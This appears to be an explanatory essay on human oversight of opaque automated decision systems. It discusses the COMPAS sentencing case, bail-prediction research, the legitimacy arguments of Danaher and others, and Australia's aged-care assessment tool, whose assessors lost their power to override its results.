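# Human oversight of automated decision systems that people cannot inspect

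## What are automated decision systems, and why can people not inspect them?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. A welfare office may use such a system to decide who qualifies for a payment, a bank to approve or refuse a loan, an employer to sort applications, and an insurer to decide which treatments to cover. The developer is the organisation that builds the software, the deployer is the agency or company that uses it to make decisions about people, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about.

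Inspecting such a system means understanding how it turned particular inputs into a particular result, well enough to judge the decision. Opacity is anything that prevents this. A claimant who wants to know why her claim failed, and whether it should have, needs this kind of inspection, and so does the official who has to sign the refusal.

### Written rules and learned models

Developers build these systems in two main ways. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions themselves, such as "if the applicant's income is below a certain figure and she has a dependent child, then pay." *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections using a large set of if/then rules. A reader can disagree with any one of these rules, but critics of MYCIN pointed out in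 the 1980s that a long list of them can still be hard to learn from.

A learned model is built differently, through machine learning. The developer picks a general mathematical form and runs a training procedure over thousands of past cases. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. Nobody writes the conditions the model ends up applying, and they may never have been put into words.

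The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, defines automated decision systems broadly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both systems that run on fixed rules and systems that use artificial intelligence. The broad definition is sensible because a person can know as little about a rule as about a model.

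### Where the human stands

Under full automation, the software's result takes effect by itself, while under decision support the software produces a recommendation and a person formally decides. The EDPS argues that if an official accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it (a tendency known as automation bias), the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the rating. This does not prove that they deferred to the software, since they may have reached the same view of the same facts, but it is hard for an outsider to tell which happened.

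Engineers and lawyers also speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". People use these phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining them by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, as when a benefits clerk must sign every refusal. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default while she watches and can stop or change them, as when refusals go out at midnight unless a supervisor stops them.

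Neither position guarantees that the person understands anything. A clerk whose signature is mandatory is in the loop even if she signs routinely. Human oversight, as the EDPS uses the term, also requires someone to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. Of these tasks, opacity threatens evaluation, because a clerk can watch a screen and press a button without knowing how a result came about.

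### Three forms of opacity

Most writers on the subject start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, which separates three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people affected by a system have not learned to read code. The third is the learned models themselves. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies Burrell's scheme to medicine, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch": training optimises over a great many dimensions at once, and the result does not break down into steps that a person could follow and interpret.

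The scheme is useful because different kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A court or a legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. A claimants' association that cannot read code can hire someone who can. Neither step removes the mismatch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people with the skill to understand a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. Besold and Uckelman are more hopeful. They think systems equipped to explain themselves could ease both the lack of skill and the mismatch, but this depends on whether the explanations match what the model computed.

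*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead distinguishes three kinds of opacity. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing. These correspond roughly to Burrell's secrecy and mismatch. "Deep" opacity concerns the information in the data and how well it holds up under new methods or further data. This third kind bears mostly on privacy, and Burrell's scheme is more practical for someone who wants to contest a decision.

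### One claim, scored twice

An invented case illustrates the difference between rules and learned models. A woman applies for a winter hardship payment. The agency scores her claim using a five-line table and pays anyone who scores at least seven points.

| Condition | Points available | On her file | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income below 1,200 | 3 | 1,150 | 3 |
| Savings below 2,000 | 2 | 2,300 | 0 |
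| Child under five at home | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Registered disability | 2 | No | 0 |
| Rent above a third of income | 1 | 400 | 1 |

She scores six, and the agency refuses her. A clerk with her file can check everything that matters in a few minutes. He can redo the addition and compare each entry with her papers. If her bank statement shows savings of 1,300 where someone typed 2,300, he can correct the entry, raise her score to eight and pay her. He can also see that the savings line made the difference. If he thinks it harsh that a few pounds either side of 2,000 can decide the outcome, he knows which line to complain about and can find out who wrote it.

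Now the agency replaces the table with a learned model. It trains 400 decision trees on 60,000 old claims, each marked as paid or refused, using about forty facts about each claimant. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests, such as whether income is below 1,174 and, if so, whether the tenancy has lasted more than fourteen months. In each tree, the claim goes through six tests and reaches an end point with a small positive or negative number. The program adds up the 400 numbers, and the agency refuses any claim whose total is below zero.

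A tree six tests deep can hold 63 tests, so a model of 400 trees may contain about 25,000. A single claim passes through six tests in each tree, or 2,400 in total. At five seconds a test, a clerk could follow the woman's claim by hand in three hours and twenty minutes. He would end with 400 small numbers and a total of, say, minus 0.08. He would know that the program had added correctly, but he could not point to any single line as the reason for the result. Savings might appear in 200 of the trees, each time in combination with other facts, so that the same 1,000 pounds raises the total in some trees and lowers it in others.

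The clerk can still compare the forty inputs with the claimant's papers and catch the typing error. If the agency lets him, he can rerun the claim with the right figure, and if the total rises above zero, the practical problem is solved. If it stays below zero, he is stuck, because he cannot tell whether the model weighed her circumstances sensibly or picked up a coincidental pattern in the old files.

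Publishing the code would not help him much. The program that runs the trees is short and much the same for every model of this type. This model differs from the others in its 25,000 thresholds and the numbers at the end points, which were set during training. Even if the agency published those too, an outsider could reproduce the refusal only with the version of the model in use that day and the woman's forty inputs exactly as the program received them. Getting minus 0.08 again would prove that the agency had applied its model faithfully, but it would not explain why a tenancy of fourteen months should count for or against anyone. No official ever decided that it should, so an explanation would have to come from the 60,000 old claims and the habits of the officials who settled them.

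The table has an advantage only for those who can see it. If the agency keeps the five-line table secret, perhaps because it fears that applicants will rearrange their savings to qualify, the woman receives a letter stating that she does not meet the criteria. She cannot know that her savings cost her the payment, so she has no reason to send in the bank statement that would correct the mistake. The table is as opaque to her as the 400 trees. Besold and Uckelman give the example of a bank loan, where the algorithm's "no" may be a reason for the refusal but gives the applicant no insight into how the refusal came about.

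### Loomis and the COMPAS score

A similar case in Wisconsin involved a prison sentence and a tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The American company Northpointe (now Equivant) designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. The tool uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending on scales from one to ten.

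Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis received two consecutive terms with a total of six years of initial confinement. He then argued that the court had violated his right to due process because he could not see how the assessment was calculated and so could not contest it. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

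The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices accepted that he could not review how COMPAS calculated his scores. But he had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (twelve times), so he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the scores unreliable. The trial judge had also stated that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. In effect, the justices treated access to the inputs and outputs as enough and did not require disclosure of the calculation.

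The justices did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS assessment must carry written cautions, including one that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to keep the weighting of factors undisclosed. The court itself had little information about how the tool used gender. Loomis said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The justices approved the use of gender without establishing which account was correct. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and they had denied Northpointe's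 request to file a brief, over her dissent.

The method Northpointe kept secret seems to have been fairly simple. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) examined the company's documentation in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Staff collect 137 variables, the program condenses these into a handful of subscales (history of violence, for example), and the risk score is a weighted sum of the subscales, the defendant's present age and the age at first arrest. Anyone with the full method could check a score, but nobody outside the company can, because the published formula shows every weight as the letter "w".

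Rudin and her colleagues tried to work out how the score depends on age, using court records from Broward County, Florida. If the score fell in a straight line with age, as the documentation implies, then the lowest scores at each age should also lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since it assumes that the records include, for most ages, someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale, and the researchers had no data for two of the subscales. They say that only the tool's designers could confirm the result.

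The formula's secrecy has also prolonged a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, a finding that Northpointe disputes. ProPublica could count those errors from scores and later arrests, without the formula. It also claimed that black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar criminal histories. That claim depended on an assumption about how the formula treats age, which Rudin and colleagues think was wrong. Outsiders can measure how a secret system affects different groups, but it is much harder for them to establish why.

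*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the barrier to inspecting COMPAS is legal and has little to do with the limits of human understanding, since a reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access. This seems right about the method but a little optimistic about individual scores. Staff enter many of the 137 variables by hand, and an error is harder to find among 137 entries than among five.

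### Many builders and too many cases

Burrell's three forms leave out two obstacles that occur in practice. One arises when several organisations each supply part of a system. Baum and Laux distinguish a system's provider (its developer) from its deployer, but even that division is too coarse for the Loomis case, where no one in the courtroom could vouch for the whole system. Northpointe held the weights. The Department of Corrections had chosen COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, and it attached the results to reports for judges, who had a different purpose. The tool compared defendants with a national sample, and Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of whether the scores held for its own population. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court did not even know which state's population the tool was comparing him with.

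Learned models can make this worse. In the hardship case, the forty facts might include an income figure from the tax office and a "residential stability" score from a data broker. The broker's score may itself be the output of another model. A contractor might train the trees, and the agency might set the cut-off. An official who wants to know why the claim failed then has to ask four organisations. Each can answer only for its own part, and some may have contracts that allow them not to answer.

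The other obstacle is volume. Suppose the agency settles 3,000 claims a day and a careful check against the five-line table takes twenty minutes. A clerk can check 24 claims in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 125 clerks, even though they all understand the table perfectly. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* describes systems that process millions of decisions a day and argues that, at that scale, the ordinary ways of contesting a decision become largely illusory. It acknowledges that human institutions have always been opaque too. But a person can question an official about one flawed judgement and get it overturned with persistence, whereas a fault in a high-volume system recurs in every similar case until somebody finds it.

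### Where such systems are in use

By 2025, according to the EDPS, organisations increasingly relied on automated decision-making to assess eligibility for social benefits, recruit staff, approve credit and make medical diagnoses. The EDPS describes these uses in general terms, without figures.

Lenders often get credit scores from a separate company. SCHUFA, a German firm, gives banks estimates of how likely a customer is to repay, and a bank employee formally makes the lending decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as an automated decision, because in practice the bank's answer followed from it (Barot, 2024, *Human supervision and decision-support systems*).

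Automated systems in medicine are easier to count when a regulator lists them. Rost reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning or other artificial intelligence, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency's list does not cover the software health insurers use to decide what to pay for, because that software is not a medical device.

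American criminal courts kept using COMPAS after Loomis, alongside two other risk tools, the Public Safety Assessment and the Level of Service Inventory. Each state makes its own choice about such tools, and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn them after criticism. According to Rost, no body monitors the tools across the states, and jurisdictions do not share data on how well the tools perform.

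## If the decisions are good, why does it matter that nobody can inspect them?

If pooled data from the American states showed that risk tools made fewer mistakes than judges working alone, Eric Loomis's complaint that he could not see how COMPAS had scored him would look weaker. Patients take drugs that nobody can fully explain, because trials show that the drugs work, and a court might treat a well-tested score the same way.

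Some of the reasons for wanting people to be able to inspect a system concern safety, because people who cannot follow a system may be unable to correct it before it does harm. Others concern what a government owes to the people it refuses, fines or locks up, and these would apply even to a system that never broke down. A good record does much to answer the worry about safety, but it is much less clear that it meets the government's obligations to those people.

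### Correction that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the safety worry in a December 1959 lecture. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But he argued that a fast machine can finish its task long before they do, so their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He therefore rejected the common assumption that people can always intervene in the machines they make.

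To stop a machine in time, an operator needs a way to stop it and must know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can switch it off any day but still goes bankrupt, because he finds out six months late that nobody is buying the bottles.

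A supervisor who can stop a benefit agency's refusals before they go out at midnight is in a similar position. She will use that power only if she knows that the night's refusals are wrong. If the fault first shows up when appeals succeed a hundred working days later, an agency that decides 3,000 claims a day will have decided 300,000 by then.

Wiener's evidence came from a checkers program at IBM. It adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the game by going back over past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat Arthur Samuel, the man who had programmed it. Samuel replied in September 1960 in *Science*, which had printed Wiener's lecture. His main argument, extracted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, was that except when a machine malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions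 a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) was still critical, writing of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complaining of people who blame the computer for human failings.

Samuel was right that a machine has no will of its own, which leaves responsibility with the people who build and use the system. The rest of his reply is harder to apply to learned models. On his account, even the fourteen-month tenancy test in the invented hardship case follows from the programmer's intentions, yet no programmer had it in mind. Knowing where the test came from does not help anyone notice, when it matters, that the agency is refusing the wrong people. Samuel's own program already showed this difficulty, since he supplied the features and the program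 worked out the weights.

Wiener's argument has limits too, because it applies only where a system works faster than people can check it and the damage is hard to undo. An agency could hold every refusal for a week, check a sample by hand, and repay anyone it had wrongly turned down. If the samples kept showing no errors, most of Wiener's worry would be gone, at least until the claimants or the economy changed. But the agency still could not tell the woman why it had refused her.

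### Programs that nobody understands any longer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that the possibility Wiener had described had become a fact by the 1970s. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large programs that many people had written and patched over the years before moving on to other work. Nobody could state the rules such a program applied, and people were afraid to change it much because altering a part no one understood might make the whole program fail.

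Weizenbaum's point also applies to software that doesn't use machine learning. Even if people wrote every rule in a program, an agency can lose the ability to inspect it through staff turnover and poor records. When a legislature then changes the conditions for a payment, the agency has to alter the program and may be unable to do so safely, even if the program has worked well for years.

The book's better-known argument, which has nothing to do with understanding, is that people ought not to give computers the task of judging. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum was prepared to suppose that a computer could sometimes reach correct verdicts, but he objected that it would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept.

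If he is right, some decisions should not be left to computers however accurate they are, but it is hard to say which. Weizenbaum ruled out computers wherever a job calls for respect, understanding and love between people. That rule fits psychotherapy well but gives little guidance on benefits, loans and job applications. Under the five-line hardship table, arithmetic alone determines whether a family gets help through the winter. Few people would call that an affront to human dignity, and many claimants would prefer it to a decision based on an official's feelings about them.

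### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on what political philosophers have written about the idea, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) complains. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, is more careful. By legitimacy he means the property that a coercive public procedure must have if it is to exercise authority over people rightfully. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. With a premise about outcomes that he defends separately, his argument runs as follows:

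1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can understand it and take part in it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Good outcomes alone do not make up for this loss.
4. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher argues that outcomes are not all that matter, because if they were, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. He finds it just as odd to care only about procedure, since a process that treated everyone with respect but led to terrible results would then be acceptable. He therefore counts both and accepts that there is a trade-off, so a large enough gain in outcomes might outweigh some loss of understanding. He does not recommend dismantling the systems, which could help an understaffed revenue service find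 tax evaders and, with careful design, might be less biased than officials. But he claims that a government relying on them gives something up even when the results are good.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to show how people can lose their understanding of a system. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated goods sit side by side, and workers collecting orders follow routes it plots. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, which apparently wastes less than shelving goods by type, but none of them could find their way around the stock without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually reach the same condition through steps that each look sensible.

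Danaher argues that a state that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them scrutinise the factors that lead it to act against them, though not every technical detail. On this view, knowing a system's purpose is not enough, so a revenue service could not just tell taxpayers that its software picks out likely evaders. He does not say exactly how much they need to know, and the first premise of his argument depends heavily on the answer. Few people understand the tax code or the workings of an appeal court, so on a strict reading most existing governments would be illegitimate. Danaher responds that relying on experts in this way is a compromise, which people should overcome if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That is a reason for concern about algocracy, but it also makes legitimacy a matter of degree.

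*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to some further wrong, such as the breach of a right or of a duty that the government owes to the public. It adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force and critics need another ground for their objection. The point about further wrongs is persuasive, because a claimant who cannot inspect a refusal loses, among other things, the chance to correct a mistake in it. The point about duties is strongest for an imagined state in which algorithms govern by themselves. When a benefit agency buys a model, its officials still have duties to claimants.

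### Are human decision-makers any easier to inspect?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect critics of opaque AI of a double standard. Nobody can trace how a judge's brain reached a verdict, and the reasons she gives may be rationalizations she came up with after deciding. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent.

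Zerilli and colleagues still want automated decisions to come with a justification. They want the kind people expect from one another, which explains what the decision was meant to achieve and what counted towards it, and they think that demanding a model's inner architecture asks too much. They have a point, because a model should be compared with real officials, who don't always know or state their true reasons.

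Hill argues that even if AI were as transparent as humans, this wouldn't show that the worry about its opacity is mistaken. He thinks people are troubled because AI is opaque in a very different way from humans. This seems right. Most people have a lifetime's practice at guessing what motivates an official and where she is likely to go wrong, but no such practice with 400 decision trees. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations.

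Stated reasons are also useful even when they are not the true cause of a decision. Suppose a magistrate says she is refusing bail because the defendant missed two earlier hearings. Her real reason may have been his manner, but she has committed herself to the one she gave. His lawyer can show that he was in hospital on one of the dates, a higher court can ask whether one missed hearing is enough, and the next defendant can point out that he has never missed any. An agency that gives only a learned model's total of minus 0.08 has committed itself to nothing that a lawyer could test in this way, even if the model is no more mysterious than the magistrate.

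### What a model might gain in bail decisions

The opacity of human decisions would matter less if people decided well, but research on bail suggests that they often do not. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to train a model made of many small decision trees, much like the model in the hardship case. The model mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

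Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 85, and the strict judge releases 75, of whom 11 fail to appear. If the model jails the ten it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 85, it also leaves 75 people free, and court records show what each of them did because the lenient judge had released them. If only seven failed to appear, the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number.

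Comparisons of this kind favoured the model. The researchers then simulated a policy for the whole city in which the model ranked every defendant by risk. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, but they found reductions in every category they examined, including violent crime. They also reported that the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. They concluded that a key problem was that judges respond to "noise" in a case as if it were useful information.

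These gains would include liberty as well as safety. Anyone who would give them up so that people can inspect the decisions owes an explanation to those who would be in jail as a result.

The citywide figures depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which the researchers based on released defendants with similar records. If a judge jailed someone because of a threat that wasn't recorded in the file, the estimate makes that defendant look safer than he was. Judges may also have cared about outcomes other than the one the model predicted. The researchers tested for both problems and still found large gains.

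It is harder to simulate how courts would use the predictions. The citywide policy replaces the judge's decision with the model's ranking, whereas courts usually give judges a recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive one. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant is later arrested for a violent offence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. So a court may gain much less than in the simulation, even if the model predicts just as well.

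### Existing law and its standard of reasons

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American administrative law can accommodate learned models if agencies use them responsibly. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it sets an intelligible principle for using it. A learning algorithm cannot run until someone has specified mathematically what it should optimise, so in their view people still choose the goal. Due process requires courts to weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the cost of further procedure, and an accurate model keeps the risk of error low. An agency can also explain what it wanted to predict and how it tested the model, even if it cannot trace a particular result. The ruling against Loomis a year earlier is consistent with their argument, since the justices accepted access to the inputs and outputs as sufficient.

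In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk largely accepts this as an account of the law. She quotes a later article (2019) in which Coglianese and Lehr wrote that an intuitive link between inputs and decision is "not at all required". She objects that democratic accountability requires more than the existing rules do. Suppose a child-protection model rates a family as high-risk because of the parents' postcode or shopping habits. Even if officials reported this cause accurately, the parents would still not know why it was right to act on it. A list of causes does not provide what Pamuk calls a justification, which is an account of why an outcome was appropriate.

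Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This would suit the bail model, because researchers can at least partly measure its results. It is harder to do where nobody has an independent record of what the right decision would have been.

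### What a good record can justify

A model's accuracy depends on what someone chose to measure it against. In the bail study, that was largely whether released defendants came back to court, which courts record. The hardship model had only past officials' decisions to learn from. Suppose it agrees with them in 96 out of 100 test cases, but those officials habitually refused people with irregular earnings who were entitled to the payment. Part of the model's high score would then come from repeating those wrongful refusals, and a model that approved the payments would have looked less accurate.

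Some decisions cannot be checked against later events. In March 2025, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups and revoking the visas of students who appear to show it. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence or grounds. Whether a post amounted to "support" is a judgement about what the post meant. No later event will show whether that judgement was right, so officials can defend it only by giving reasons.

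Pamuk wants governments to focus on justifying the system as a whole. Officials would explain why they chose a particular target, how well the training served it, and who gains and loses. They can do this even for a model that nobody can inspect, because people made those choices. Voters could then debate whether a missed court date justifies jailing anyone. But a good defence of the policy may not explain why a particular person lost her visa or her winter payment.

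Error rates have the same limitation. Suppose a careful review finds that officials wrongly settle 300 of the hardship agency's 3,000 daily claims, while the model wrongly settles only 200. The agency then has a strong reason to use the model, but the 200 may include people whom the officials would have paid. Telling one of these claimants that the model settles fourteen claims in fifteen correctly does not help her. She is entitled to the money if she meets the conditions, and if she does not, the agency should be able to tell her which one she failed.

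How much explanation a prediction needs depends partly on what happens after it. A revenue service might use an opaque model to choose whom to audit. An audit is a burden, and the service should make sure that it does not fall unfairly on one group. But any tax bill that follows is based on undeclared income, which the taxpayer can dispute with her own records without knowing why the model picked her. In this case, a good record of accuracy can do much to justify using the model. When a judge jails a man because a model ranks him as likely to abscond, however, the prediction itself is the reason for holding him, and being in jail prevents him from disproving it by turning up for his hearing.

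## Who holds control once a decision is delegated to software?

When a judge jails a man because of a model's prediction, control over that decision is divided among several people. The judge could have released him, but she did not choose what the model predicts or what score counts as "high risk". Officials made those choices without ever seeing his file. A court administrator might be able to withdraw the tool from every courtroom in the city, though probably not before his trial. If he sues, he may end up suing a county that bought the software from someone else.

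Control over a delegated decision can be divided into four powers: setting the rule, overriding the system's result for a particular person, stopping the system for everybody, and answering for the result. For a learned model, setting the rule includes choosing its target, training cases and cut-off. Answering for the result means explaining it, putting it right and accepting blame where it is due. An experienced official with paper files might hold much of all four powers over the claims on her desk. Software tends to divide them among people who seldom meet, and can leave one of the powers with nobody.

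### From the front desk to the design office

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described part of the shift in control from officials to software. "Street-level bureaucrats" is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's name for officials such as welfare caseworkers, who deal with the public directly and whose many small judgements add up to policy. Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three stages in how the Netherlands awarded student grants and collected traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official reads the file and decides. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, the official types the facts into fixed fields, and the software leads the official to a result. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, no official handles the ordinary case. For example, a camera records a speeding car, a computer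 finds the owner, and the fine goes out by post.

When software applies a law, some of the discretion that the law leaves to officials passes to the people who specify the software. Suppose a student gets a larger grant if she lives away from her parents. Someone has to turn "lives away" into a condition that a computer can test, which means deciding whether a student who goes home every weekend qualifies. A caseworker would have decided this for one student at a time, but the person who writes the specification decides it for all of them, usually without meeting any. Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since favouritism and fatigue do not affect a computer. They worried, however, that system designers now make choices close to lawmaking without a legislature watching, and that rigidly applied rules will harm people with unusual cases. They expected the change mainly in agencies that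 issue large numbers of formal decisions, and much less in work such as teaching.

Two recent Australian cases partly fit this account. Both systems follow written rules, so neither is as complex as 400 decision trees, but in both cases the officials closest to the person affected by the decision had no working way to override the result.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

On 1 November 2025, Australia began a programme called Support at Home, which pays for care that lets older people stay out of residential homes. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, an assessor interviews the applicant and enters information about their mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances into a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool converts the answers into scores and uses rules to assign the applicant to one of eight funding classifications. A separate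 algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits.

The eight levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, and a result one level too low can cost someone between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The article says the scores came from experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers implied. The best method would have been to assess many people, record the care they went on to need, and check whether that care produced good outcomes, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The tool combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. Some of those errors may cancel out, but without a study of outcomes nobody knows how many.

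The Australian National Audit Office calls the algorithm "rules-based" in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. It is therefore like the five-line hardship table, but longer. For most of the algorithm's first year, the public could not see how its rules used answers to determine funding.

HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, but lost this ability when the programme started. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to officials at a Senate hearing, the government had decided to remove the override more than a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Guidance of October 2025 then barred staff from changing a home-support level. An internal email of 14 October, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related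 to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), gives officials' agreed position that delegates (the staff who formally make the decision) determine the level under section 78 of the new Aged Care Act, by methods the law prescribes.

A person still formally makes the decision, but she can depart from the algorithm's result only in what Open Forum calls a small set of pre-defined circumstances. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. They keep some judgement. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes that they help prepare the support plan and approve certain services, within the limits the algorithm has set.

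This goes beyond what Bovens and Zouridis described, because here the designers lost control too. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the tool and shaped its questions. She told reporters that she felt "fury" when the government turned it into a prescriptive algorithm, which made the answers binding.

### What the reviews reveal

An applicant who disagrees with her level can ask for a review. Older people made 989 such requests under the new arrangements, compared with 170 in the previous full year. Aged Care Guide reports that, in finalised cases, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These categories account for only 541 of the 989 requests.

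Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they considered on the merits, or 59 per cent. That rate can't be applied to everyone whose funding the algorithm set, because people who ask for a review mostly have some reason to think they did badly, and those who persist to a ruling probably have the strongest cases. The categories also don't separate results that changed because an assessor had ticked the wrong box from results that were wrong although every answer was right. The jump from 170 is hard to interpret too, since the whole home-care programme changed on the day the override was removed. Still, a fair number of wrong or doubtful decisions got past the assessor. The figures don't show how many more there were among people who never applied for a review, some of whom will have been too ill or too tired to do so.

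### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies. He opened an inquiry into the tool in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how assessors' answers produced the result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules, and the other called for a body to audit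 automated decisions.

The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

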